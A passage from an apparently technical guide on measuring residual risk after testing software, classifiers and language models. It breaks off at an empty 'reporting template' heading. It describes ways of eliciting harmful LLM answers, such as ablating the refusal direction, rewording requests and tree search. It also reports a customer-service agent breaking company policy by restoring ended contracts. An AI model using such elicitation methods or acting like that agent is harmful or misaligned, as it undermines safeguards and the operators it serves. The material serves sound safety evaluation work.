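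Very low probabilities are hard to check. On libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, the measured probability fell to 1 in 100 million in under two minutes, while the corrected estimate took over nine hours. But the fuzzer had run only about half a million inputs in those two minutes. It probably found nothing new in the next half million, and whenever that happened, the researchers recorded the lowest rate they had measured at any time in the run. The estimate was always based on at least one singleton, so it couldn't fall to 1 in 100 million until the fuzzer had run 100 million inputs, which took about five hours.

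A tester who stops the first time the estimate falls below the chosen level will also tend to stop when it is low by chance. One remedy is to run a further batch of fixed size at that point, and to decide whether to stop based on how many inputs in that batch show something new.

### The estimate describes the fuzzer

A low discovery probability means *this* fuzzer is unlikely to find anything new soon. A different fuzzer, even a very simple one, may find many bugs the next day without contradicting the estimate.

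For example, the second tester of the list function uses values that are almost never in the list, so there is a 99% chance that all of its first 1,000 trials return nothing. In that case it has seen one behaviour 1,000 times and has no singletons, so the estimate is zero. The first tester hits the fault once in ten trials.

According to Böhme, a fuzzer that generates only well-formed files can't be used to estimate the risk from malformed ones, and one that never exceeds a certain file size can't be used to estimate the risk from larger files. Ecologists have the same problem with a net that lets small insects through, because no statistic calculated from the catch can show how many escaped.

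When the estimate gets very low, it therefore often makes sense to change the search, for example by starting from different files or using another kind of tool. The estimate also can't be used as a failure rate in use, because users and attackers don't choose inputs the way the fuzzer does.

### Forecasting a language model's worst queries

Counting singletons works for behaviours that either appear or don't. When a test measures a quantity instead, the tester can use *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics, to estimate how extreme that quantity might become in a longer search. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies it to fuzzers that look for large differences in how a program treats similar inputs.

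Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply it to language models. A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to people who send billions. Even if all 1,000 answers are harmless, some queries may have been much more likely than others to produce a harmful answer. The researchers measure this likelihood, called the *elicitation probability*, for each query and use the highest values to forecast what a larger number of queries would produce.

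Measuring such small probabilities by sampling would take too long. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so a tester can calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This takes a single pass through the model, even if the answer would appear only once in a billion samples.

The method converts each probability p into a score:

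score = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. Extreme value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

The researchers fit the straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score that only one query in n should exceed. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor.

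For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. If the pattern continues, the forecast is:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6 | 1 in a million |
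| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

The forecast is sensitive to the few values it is based on. If the second measurement had been 10^−5.5 instead of 10^−6, the forecast for a million queries would be 1 in 61.

The same forecasts can give an estimate of the chance that at least one of many queries gets a harmful answer, which can be high even when each query is unlikely to get one.

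Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

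Most of these tests concerned the probability of one particular sentence, but a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled hundreds of answers per query and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce harmful answers more than half the time.

The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt their queries to the model's answers. It also assumes that the ten highest scores show the shape of the tail. If one query in 100,000 uses a trick that nearly always works, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such query, and nothing in the other scores would reveal it.

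The researchers suggest that forecasts could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. Their experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, which is twice as far on the method's logarithmic scale. The paper gives no uncertainty range for its forecasts.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

In April 2026, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, offered a way to measure the probability of *any* harmful answer to a query. They first showed why one answer per query isn't enough. They put 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the models' safety training, to five small open models. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one answer the automated judge called harmful:

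| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may be false alarms, because the judge had 10,000 chances to err on each request, as with the Best-of-N attack. An error rate of one in 10,000 would make a harmless model appear to fail on 63% of requests. The judge must have erred less often than that on Olmo 3's answers, since only 18% of requests produced a flagged answer, but its error rate may differ from one model to another.

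Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so the researchers used *importance sampling*. The tester samples from an altered model that gives harmful answers often, then corrects for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts with the weight

probability under the real model / probability under the altered model

and each harmless answer counts as zero. The average over all samples is the estimate.

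Suppose the real model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and the altered model gives it with probability 0.5. The tester samples from the altered model and weights each appearance of the answer by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 100 samples, the answer should appear about 50 times, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, the real model's probability. A tester who took 100 samples from the real model would have a 99% chance of not seeing the answer at all.

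Angell and colleagues made the altered model by comparing the real model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finding the direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it. To keep the answers similar to the real model's, they also mixed in the real model's predictions or switched back to the real model after the first few tokens.

With 500 to 1,000 samples, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. With 500, it could estimate the probability of a type of answer that occurs about once in 10,000 samples. An ordinary sample of 500 would have only a 5% chance of containing one.

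The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, though, some of which are as low as 5 in a trillion. An event with a probability far below 1 in 10,000 will usually not appear in 10,000 samples, and the researchers left out the requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer.

Importance sampling can also miss a kind of harm that the altered model rarely produces. Suppose the real model gives a second harmful answer with probability 0.0009, bringing the true total to 0.001, but the altered model gives that answer only once in a million samples. In 1,000 samples, the second answer will almost certainly not appear, and the estimate will be about 0.0001, a tenth of the true total. If it does appear once, it counts as 900 occurrences and raises the estimate to about 0.9. The average over very many repetitions is correct, but nearly every individual estimate is too low and looks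 stable.

Small changes in wording can matter more than any of these errors. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 of the requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. An accurate estimate for one wording of a request can therefore be very wrong for another.

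If a share s of queries exceeds some level of risk, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)^n. The researchers used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request could end up in both groups. Predicting the risk for new subjects would be harder.

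The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so an outside tester who can only send queries can't use it.

### A floor under the risk

In July 2026, Nazeri and colleagues also applied Clopper and Pearson's bounds to language models. They describe a method that proves a lower bound on the probability of harm. It treats all possible answers to a prompt as a tree. Each possible first token is a branch from the root, each possible second token is a branch from the first, and so on. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the probabilities of the tokens leading to it.

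The search follows the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. When the oracle flags a partial answer as harmful, the search adds that partial answer's probability to a running total and goes no further down the branch, because every continuation contains the harmful part. The model can give every answer the search counts, and the search counts none of them twice, so the total can never exceed the true probability of harm.

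Suppose the model begins its answer with "Sure" with probability 0.01 and then gives harmful instructions with probability 0.02. That branch contributes 0.0002 to the risk. If a second branch contributes 0.0001, the true risk is at least 0.0003, whatever the rest of the tree contains. This lower bound holds even if the search uses unreliable hints about where to look.

A floor on a risk refutes any claim that the risk is lower. In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens produced no harmful answers. With the same budget, the tree search proved a floor of about 1 in 2.4 million, which refutes any claim that the risk is below one in a billion. If the true risk were equal to the floor, a tester would need about seven million ordinary answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful one.

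The refutation depends on the oracle judging answers correctly. In most of the experiments, the oracle was a list of keywords. For a prompt about robbing banks, the list included "gun", "fire" and "tunnel", so a refusal that mentioned a gun would have counted as harmful. Someone has to read the answers before treating the floor as proof of harm.

A floor cannot certify that a model is safe, because it leaves out everything the search hasn't found. With the bank-robbery prompt and Llama 3.1 8B, the proven floor was about 4 in a billion. In the same setting, 8.6% of ordinary samples were harmful by the same oracle, a rate about 20 million times higher. With a prompt about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the floor was about 6 in 10^16, while 10% of ordinary samples were harmful.

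Comparing floors is just as risky. In another experiment, the researchers raised the number of most likely tokens the model could choose from at each step from 10 to 20 and changed nothing else. The floor rose from about 1 in 10^17 to about 2 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling found no harm at either setting, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the model and how much from the search.

To certify safety, a tester needs an upper bound on the risk, which the tree can provide in principle. If the search has found harmful answers with total probability F and complete harmless answers with total probability G, the true risk lies between F and 1 − G. In the small example, F is 0.03%. If G is 20%, the risk could be anywhere from 0.03% to 80%.

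Raising G to nearly 1 is impractical for long answers. Even if the model gave each token in a 100-token answer a probability of 90%, the whole answer would have a probability of only about 1 in 38,000. To prove that the probability of a harmful answer is at most one in a million, the search would have to find and check harmless answers whose probabilities add up to at least 99.9999%.

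## Reporting a margin instead of a pass

A test requires a car's speed to stay below 120. One car reaches 60 and another reaches 119.6. Both pass, but the second came much closer to failing, and recording only "pass" loses that information. The *margin* is the measured distance between the observed behaviour and the nearest violation. A falsifier can use the margin to guide its search, because a shrinking margin shows that the search is moving towards a violation.

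### Turning a rule into a number

For the property "speed always stays below 120", the margin of a run is the smallest value of 120 minus speed during that run. The run satisfied the property if the margin is positive and violated it if the margin is negative.

Engineers often write such properties in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions that change over time. In 2009, Fainekos and Pappas gave a way to calculate how far a run is from violating a formula in a closely related logic. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, did the same for signal temporal logic. The rules below follow the definitions in Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*:

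| Property | Margin |
|---|---|
| Speed is below 120 at one moment | 120 − speed |
| Not A | The margin of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | The larger of the two margins |
| Always A | The smallest margin of A during the period |
| Eventually A | The largest margin of A during the period |

"Always" works like a long chain of "and", with one term for each moment, and "eventually" like a long chain of "or".

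Suppose a test records a car's speed once a second:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 90 | 105 | 118 | 112 | 95 |
| 120 − speed | 30 | 15 | 2 | 8 | 25 |

The margin for "always below 120" is 2, from second 2.

The rules also combine. The property "whenever the speed is above 110, it falls below 100 within two seconds" means that always, either the speed is at most 110 or it eventually falls below 100 in the next two seconds. At second 2, the margin for "at most 110" is 110 − 118 = −8. For "below 100", the margins at seconds 2, 3 and 4 are −18, −12 and 5, and "eventually" takes the largest, 5. "Or" then takes the larger of −8 and 5, which is 5. The same calculation gives 20 at second 0 and 5 at second 1. "Always" takes the smallest of these three results, so the run satisfies the property with a margin of 5.

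A margin of 5 means that any other run whose speed differs from this run's by less than 5 at every moment also satisfies the property.

### Searching for the smallest margin

A falsifier for a control system simulates a run, calculates its margin, and uses the result to choose the next input. It stops when the margin is negative.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car that must not exceed 120 in its first 20 seconds. The falsifier sets the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three, and the simulator fills in the values between them, so each input is a list of ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6, a margin of 0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, so the margin is −0.21 and the falsifier has found a violation.

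This requirement is part of a yearly competition for falsifiers. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, give the results of ten runs per tool, with a general limit of 1,500 simulations per run. In the version where inputs change only in fixed steps, the tools did very differently on the speed limit:

| Tool | How it chooses inputs | Runs that found a violation | Average simulations in those runs |
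|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | At random | 0 of 10 | – |
| ARIsTEO | Searches a faster approximate model | 0 of 10 | – |
| ATheNA | Combines the margin with an engineer's hints | 0 of 10 | – |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Fits a statistical model of the margin | 5 of 10 | 1,132 |
| ForeSee | Searches parts of the formula separately | 8 of 10 | 473 |
| CRLFal | Learns by reinforcement | 10 of 10 | 31 |
| GLLMPro | Asks the language model GPT-5 | 10 of 10 | 1 |

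The comparison is slightly uneven because CRLFal had a limit of 100 simulations, while Ψ-TaLiRo shared its 1,500 among all the requirements for the same car.

Random search found no violation in 15,000 simulations. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the share of random inputs that break the speed limit is 1 in 5,000. That bound may well be correct, but GPT-5 found a violation on the first attempt every time. Even full throttle exceeds the limit by only about 0.2, so nearly every random input passes. Anyone who knows what a throttle does would try full throttle first.

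Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps. When they gave a small language model, GPT-5 nano, only numbered inputs and the resulting margins, it needed 25 simulations on average and failed in one run out of ten. When they also gave it the requirement and the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed", it succeeded in every run, after 1.4 simulations on average.

Language models did much worse on some other requirements. One concerned a neural network that controls the position of a magnet. With a limit of 100 simulations, a larger model, GPT-5 mini, found a violation in one of ten runs. Random search with a limit of 1,500 found one in all ten of its runs, after 39 simulations on average.

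The margin can also be a poor guide. When a requirement is about which gear a car is in, small changes to the throttle often leave the margin the same, so it doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to a violation. GPT-5 mini never found a violation of two such requirements, although another tool, FReaK, found violations of both in fewer than ten simulations on average. When a requirement combines engine speed, in thousands of revolutions per minute, with road speed, the larger numbers can hide changes in the smaller ones if the margin is calculated by taking a minimum or maximum. ForeSee searches each part of the formula separately to try to avoid this.

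One tool's absence can change what a competition seems to show. In 2026, no tool found a violation of the requirement that the pressure in a simulated steam condenser stay between 87 and 87.5 for five seconds. FReaK, which had found a violation in all ten runs in 2025, after 45 simulations on average, did not take part.

### An upper bound and a lower bound

The smallest margin a search finds is an upper bound on the true smallest margin, because an untried input may give a smaller one. After the run that reached 119.6, a tester knew that the car's smallest margin was at most 0.42. The full-throttle run lowered that bound to −0.21. Further searching can lower the bound but never raise it.

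A *certificate* is a proved lower bound on the margin. Together, the two results form a bracket:

certificate ≤ true smallest margin ≤ smallest margin found

If the certificate is above zero, the property holds for every input it covers. If the smallest margin found is below zero, the property is false. If zero lies between the two, the question is still open, and the gap between them shows how much remains unknown. A tester should report both numbers, because a search result of 0.4 with a certificate of 0.3 is far more reassuring than the same result without one.

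The share of images on which a classifier is robust has a similar bracket. For the image classifier on which α,β-CROWN often timed out, the proofs show that this share is at least 60.3%, and the known failures show that it is at most 74.6%.

A statistical estimate cannot replace the certificate. Part-X, another method in the falsification competition, estimates the share of inputs that violate a requirement and gives a 95% upper confidence bound on that share. For one requirement about the distance between two cars, Part-X found no violation and gave an upper bound of zero, but CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations in eight of ten runs. For another requirement about the same cars, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero even though it had found violations in 19 of its 20 runs. The violating share may have been too small for its sampling to detect. Khandait and colleagues chose not to analyse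 these bounds in depth.

### Covering the gaps between tests

One way to get a lower bound is to limit how quickly the margin can change. Suppose it changes by at most L, called a *Lipschitz constant*, per unit of distance between inputs. If a tested input has margin m, the margin stays above zero for every input closer than m/L, so none of those inputs violates the property.

Suppose a system takes one number between 0 and 1, and L is 10. A tester runs 101 tests, at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Every possible input is within 0.005 of a tested one, so its margin is at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 lower than the margin at that tested input. If every tested margin is above 0.05, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

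The tester can often run fewer tests. A margin of 2 at an input rules out violations within 0.2 on either side, so the tester can skip other points in that range. Where the margin is small, the tester needs a finer grid.

A low enough limit on L rules out the kind of violation that a search can miss. In the earlier example, a network's output peaked at 0.9 except on a spike that reached 1.2 and took up one thousandth of the range. If the range is 0 to 1, the output has to rise by at least 0.3 within a distance of 0.0005, so L is at least 600. A proof that L is at most 10 would show that no such spike exists. The tester must prove the limit rather than estimate it from the tests, because tests that missed the spike would also miss its steep sides.

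This method quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, and an image has thousands of inputs or more. Even with ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, a grid with the same spacing has about 100^10, or 10^20, points. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take about three million years.

With a neural network, a tester can avoid the grid and use the formula m/L to clear a region around one image. The difficulty is finding a good value of L. Calculating it exactly is impractical for large networks, so a common shortcut is to find a limit for each layer and multiply the limits together. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, compared this product with the steepest change that a gradient-guided search could find close to the test images:

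| Image classifier | Steepest change found | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 235 | 23.4 billion |
| ResNet-110, trained on noisy images | 19 | 9.7 billion |
| LiResNet | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet, trained on noisy images | 4.8 | 6 |

For the ordinary ResNet-110, the proved limit certifies a region whose radius is about 100 million times smaller than it would be if 235 were the true maximum. This certificate is correct but too small to be useful. LiResNet is designed to keep the product low, and its proved limit is only 1.7 times the steepest change found. Training on noisy images made both classifiers less sensitive, but the proved limit for ResNet-110 barely reflects the improvement.

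The method doesn't work for most ordinary software, where changing one bit of the input can turn a correct result into a crash.

### Certifying a classifier by adding noise

*Randomised smoothing* gives a lower bound without looking inside the network. The tester makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise to each, and runs the network on all of them. The noise changes each number in the image by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The *smoothed classifier* returns the most common label.

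Suppose the network labels a share p of the noisy copies "cat". An attacker changes the original image by a distance r, which moves every noisy copy by r. To find a safe radius, we need to know how much this could reduce the share labelled "cat".

The worst case is a network that says "cat" only on the side that the cloud is moving away from, with a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. The copies on that side are the ones that the move makes less likely by the largest factor, so no other arrangement with the same p loses more. A share p of a bell curve lies below Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The boundary is therefore σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the move, it is σΦ⁻¹(p) − r from the altered one. "Cat" keeps more than half the copies as long as that distance is positive, so the label cannot change within the radius

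R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

If 84% of the noisy copies are labelled "cat", Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1, so the certified radius is about σ.

Cohen and colleagues proved this result in 2019. Li (2026) describes the usual procedure in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*. The tester first uses a small batch of noisy copies to choose the label. Because p isn't known exactly, the tester then uses a second, fresh batch to compute a lower confidence bound on p by Clopper and Pearson's method. If the bound is 0.5 or less, the classifier declines to answer. Otherwise, the tester puts the bound into the formula in place of p.

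When all n copies in the second batch get the same label, the calculation is the same as for a clean run. With an allowed error of 0.001, the lower bound is the value of p for which p^n = 0.001. For σ = 0.5, this gives:

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

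Using a thousand times as many copies makes the radius only about two and a half times as large. The limit is lower if the labels are not unanimous. If a network labels 90% of noisy copies "cat", the radius cannot exceed 0.64 with this amount of noise, however many copies the tester uses.

More noise raises the radius for a given p, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers p. The network therefore usually needs training on noisy inputs. Li applied the method to language models that detect attacks in network traffic. On two datasets, the models gave a correct and certified answer in 14% to 57% of cases without this training, and in 68% to 100% with it.

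The allowed error applies to each certificate separately. A tester who certifies 1,000 images with an error of 0.001 should expect up to one certificate to be too large.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so it does not apply to the product if a company certifies that version but deploys the original network to save time. The time saved can be large. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives an example with the ImageNet collection of photographs in which it took 2,000 runs of the network to label and certify each image.

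They also propose a certificate that needs much less computation, with only one run after the 50 that choose the label, but it gives no guarantee for individual images. It limits how often, on average over many images, it approves a prediction that an attack has changed. This average stays below a chosen level, such as 5%. In their example, it approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full method. A reader needs to know which kind of certificate a report uses, because the rate for one type of image may be much higher than an average of 5%.

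Each certificate also covers only one input, so a certificate for one photograph of a stop sign does not apply to another photograph of the same sign.

Finally, the certificate covers only one kind of change, usually measured as straight-line distance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A radius of 0.75 covers a change of 0.75 to one of those numbers, but if an attacker changes all of them equally, it covers a change of only 0.0019 to each, about half a step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Rotating the image slightly can move it much further than 0.75, although a person would hardly notice.

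A tester who knows what an attacker can do should choose a certificate to match. Li added noise only to features that an attacker controls directly, such as packet size. One dataset had 14 such features. If an attacker can change each by up to 0.05, the total distance can reach 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19, so the certificate's radius must be at least that large to cover every combination.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

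Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, mainly because a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label and does not show that the current label is right. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog", the altered picture can also have a certificate, which guarantees that small changes will not turn the label back to "cat".

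They give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same label with probability 0.75. Every input gets a certificate, but the classifier is useless.

The problem also occurs in less extreme cases, as the ImageNet results of Zargarbashi and colleagues show. At a radius of 0.14, the full method certified 70% of the images, but only 56% were both certified and correctly labelled, so about one in five certified predictions was wrong even without an attack.

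Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for a violation, which makes the search easier. They add that people who hear that a model has a "guarantee" may neglect other defences, and they fear that the result will be "security theater".

Cullen and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They accept this but think false confidence could outweigh the benefit. The second is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists, who understand their limits. Cullen and colleagues reply that other people will rely on the specialists' claims, so those claims need to state the certificates' limits.

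Zargarbashi and colleagues defend certificates on different grounds, though they do not present this as a reply. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most r, and the image that arrives has a certificate of radius r. The original image must then lie within the certified region, so any change the attacker made did not affect the label.

Cullen and colleagues agree that the label is stable if the attacker stays within the certified distance. The disagreement is mostly about whether a defender can count on the attacker staying there. The defence by Zargarbashi and colleagues is convincing when something physically limits the attacker. For images uploaded by strangers, nothing keeps an attacker within 0.14, and a change several times larger may still be invisible. The certificate is then useful for ruling out a class of small attacks, but the model's owner still needs to check the model's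 accuracy and defend against larger changes.

The two papers also differ on how to interpret a missing certificate. Cullen and colleagues think it is the only reliable information a defender can act on. But Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that certificates are sound without being complete, so an input without one may still be safe. With smoothing, a certificate may be missing because the tester used too few noisy copies. A missing certificate is a good reason to inspect an input more closely, but it is not evidence of an attack.

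### Buffers in tests of dangerous capabilities

Some AI developers test whether a model is close to having a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. No formula gives the distance to that point, but developers can leave a margin by setting the test to raise an alarm at a lower level of capability than the one they are worried about. The gap between the two levels is called a *safety buffer*.

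Early company policies measured this gap in effective compute, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for a new round of tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and set the initial buffer at sixfold. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and called for an adequate buffer without specifying its size. Both companies have since revised these policies.

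Anthropic based its figure on the interval between tests. A model that barely avoids triggering the alarm could be trained with up to four times as much effective compute before the next test. If reaching the dangerous level takes six times as much, the model should still be below it, with a factor of 1.5 left for error.

This resembles the argument from a Lipschitz constant, with compute in place of distance. But the size of the buffer is a judgement rather than a certificate, because nobody has proved a limit on how quickly a dangerous capability can grow with compute, and a model can also become more capable without further training if someone gives it better instructions or tools. Anthropic and Google DeepMind partly allowed for such improvements by also planning tests every three months, or after three months' worth of progress in fine-tuning.

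As in any search, the margin measured in such a test is an upper bound on the true margin. Suppose the alarm is set at a score of 50% and a model scores 30%. The margin seems to be 20 points, but another team might get 45% from the same model with better instructions, which would leave only 5. To justify a buffer, a developer could measure how much outside experts raised the scores of its earlier models after it had finished its own tests. If they gained 25 points on one model, a buffer of 20 points is too small.

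## Writing and judging the statement of residual risk

Testers often report a clean run as "no violations found", which could describe a million well-chosen trials or ten careless ones. Readers must then guess the chance of failure, and many will guess zero. A more useful report states the *residual risk*, the probability of failure that remains possible after testing, for a specified way of using the system.

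### The parts of a usable statement

| Part | What to write |
|---|---|
| Property and oracle | The exact claim, and who or what decided whether a run broke it |
| System version | The model or build, its settings and tools, and the safeguards that were on |
| Inputs covered | Where the inputs came from and which kind of use they represent |
| Search method and budget | How the tester chose inputs, how many trials finished, why the others didn't, and how many earlier attempts there were |
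| Detection rate | How many planted or known violations the search caught, out of how many, for each kind |
| Bound or margin | The number, its confidence level and the unit it counts |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the number to hold |
| Not tested | The inputs, users and kinds of failure that the search left out |

A reader needs the detection rate to tell a strong search from a weak one, and will probably apply that number too widely unless the tester also lists what they left out.

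The system version goes out of date fastest. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes that each piece of evidence about an AI system carry an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. Under the default rules, a major update to the model invalidates any result that depends critically on the model. But a test of a server that rejects refunds above a limit, whatever the model writes, can remain valid after the update. Srivastava has not yet tested whether these rules lead to better decisions.

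### Proved, violated and unknown

Most systems have many properties to check, which *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) calls obligations. The paper sorts them by whether the system meets them and whether somebody has proved, under stated assumptions, that it does. Every obligation that the system violates is among the unproved ones, because a sound proof never covers a violation.

Nobody knows the full set of violations, so a tester can record only the confirmed ones. The record therefore lists each obligation as proved, violated or unknown. The unknown obligations include some that the system meets and some that it violates without anyone having noticed.

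Suppose a payment service has 100 obligations. A verifier proves 40 and testers confirm violations of three, which leaves 57 unknown. If the testers then test 30 of the 57 and find no violations, all 57 are still unknown. The tests may support a bound on the failure rate for those 30, but they don't prove any of them. The three violated obligations don't become "proved" when developers fix the violations either, because the repaired system is a new version that needs its own assessment.

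A long list of unknowns doesn't show that any violation exists. Multiplying the number of unknowns by the system's average defect rate is also an unreliable way to estimate violations, because the unproved obligations are not a random sample and may be the hardest ones.

Entries under "violated" need confirmation too. Suppose 1% of the findings that reach an automated checker are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the incorrect ones. Then only 48% of the findings it accepts are correct.

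### A rule with no violation in 456 runs

In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) applies a similar record to AI agents. The example is a telephone company's customer-service agent, with 456 recorded runs (four attempts at each of 114 tasks). Huang marks each obligation as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed, and names the evidence or the missing premise.

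Test runs can establish some claims and not others. Of the 20 rules that Huang took from the company's policy, seven had no violations. Huang marks these seven as established on the recorded runs, which means only that each rule came up at least once and no run broke it. Huang marks a claim about how often the agent will fail its tasks in service as "not established", because there is no description of the tasks that real customers bring and the runs are not independent.

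One rule allows the agent at most one tool call per message. It applied in all 456 runs, and the agent never broke it. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.66%. Huang instead counts the 114 tasks as the independent units, which gives a bound of 2.6%. This is cautious because it gives four attempts at the same task no more weight than one.

A bound also covers only the rule as written. Another rule requires the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling extra data, and the agent never broke it in the 181 runs where it applied. In one of those runs, the agent checked twice, saw that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, said that plenty was left, and then sold the customer a $2 top-up.

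A bound for one oracle doesn't apply to another either. The benchmark's own scoring marked 231 runs as failures, and adding a rule checker and two further methods raised the number of flagged runs to 407. In 30 runs the agent restored a phone line after reading that its contract had ended, which the policy forbids, and the benchmark scored 22 of those runs as successes. Huang doesn't count the 49 unflagged runs as compliant, since each method detects only its own kind of failure.

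Huang then considers a gate, a program that refuses forbidden calls before they take effect. On the recorded runs, it rejected all 30 restorations. If every such call has to pass through the gate, the gated system follows the rule without exception. The 30 violations still count against the system without the gate. There is no evidence on whether the gated system follows the other 19 rules, because nobody has tested what the agent does after a refusal.

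### How much evidence a decision needs

Kaur calculates how many independent clean prompts each kind of claim requires, comparing an unacceptable harm rate with a rate half as high. "Odds" here means the odds that the model has the unacceptable rate.

| Claim after a clean run | Unacceptable rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some 95% upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
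| Odds fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| An unacceptable model passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur assumes that a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts. With that limit, a run that finds no violations can't halve the odds that the violation rate is 1 in 100,000. A developer worried about harm that rare needs another kind of evidence.

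The costs of the two possible mistakes determine how far the odds have to fall. Let L be the cost of releasing an unacceptable model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and let O be the odds before the test. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost once the odds are at or below 1/L, so the test has to reduce them by a factor of at least

L × O

If a wrong release does 100 times as much harm as a needless delay and the odds of a violation start even, the test evidence has to cut those odds a hundredfold to justify release. If earlier evidence had already brought the odds down to 1 to 9, a cut of about elevenfold would be enough. If the odds started at 9 to 1, the test would have to cut them 900-fold.

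The same reasoning shows why a model should not always fail because of one harmful answer. Suppose a test of 520 prompts produces exactly one. A model with a harm rate of 1% would produce about five on average, and one with a rate of 0.5% would produce two or three. The observed result is nearly seven times as likely at the lower rate, so it is evidence for 0.5% over 1%.

### A reporting template

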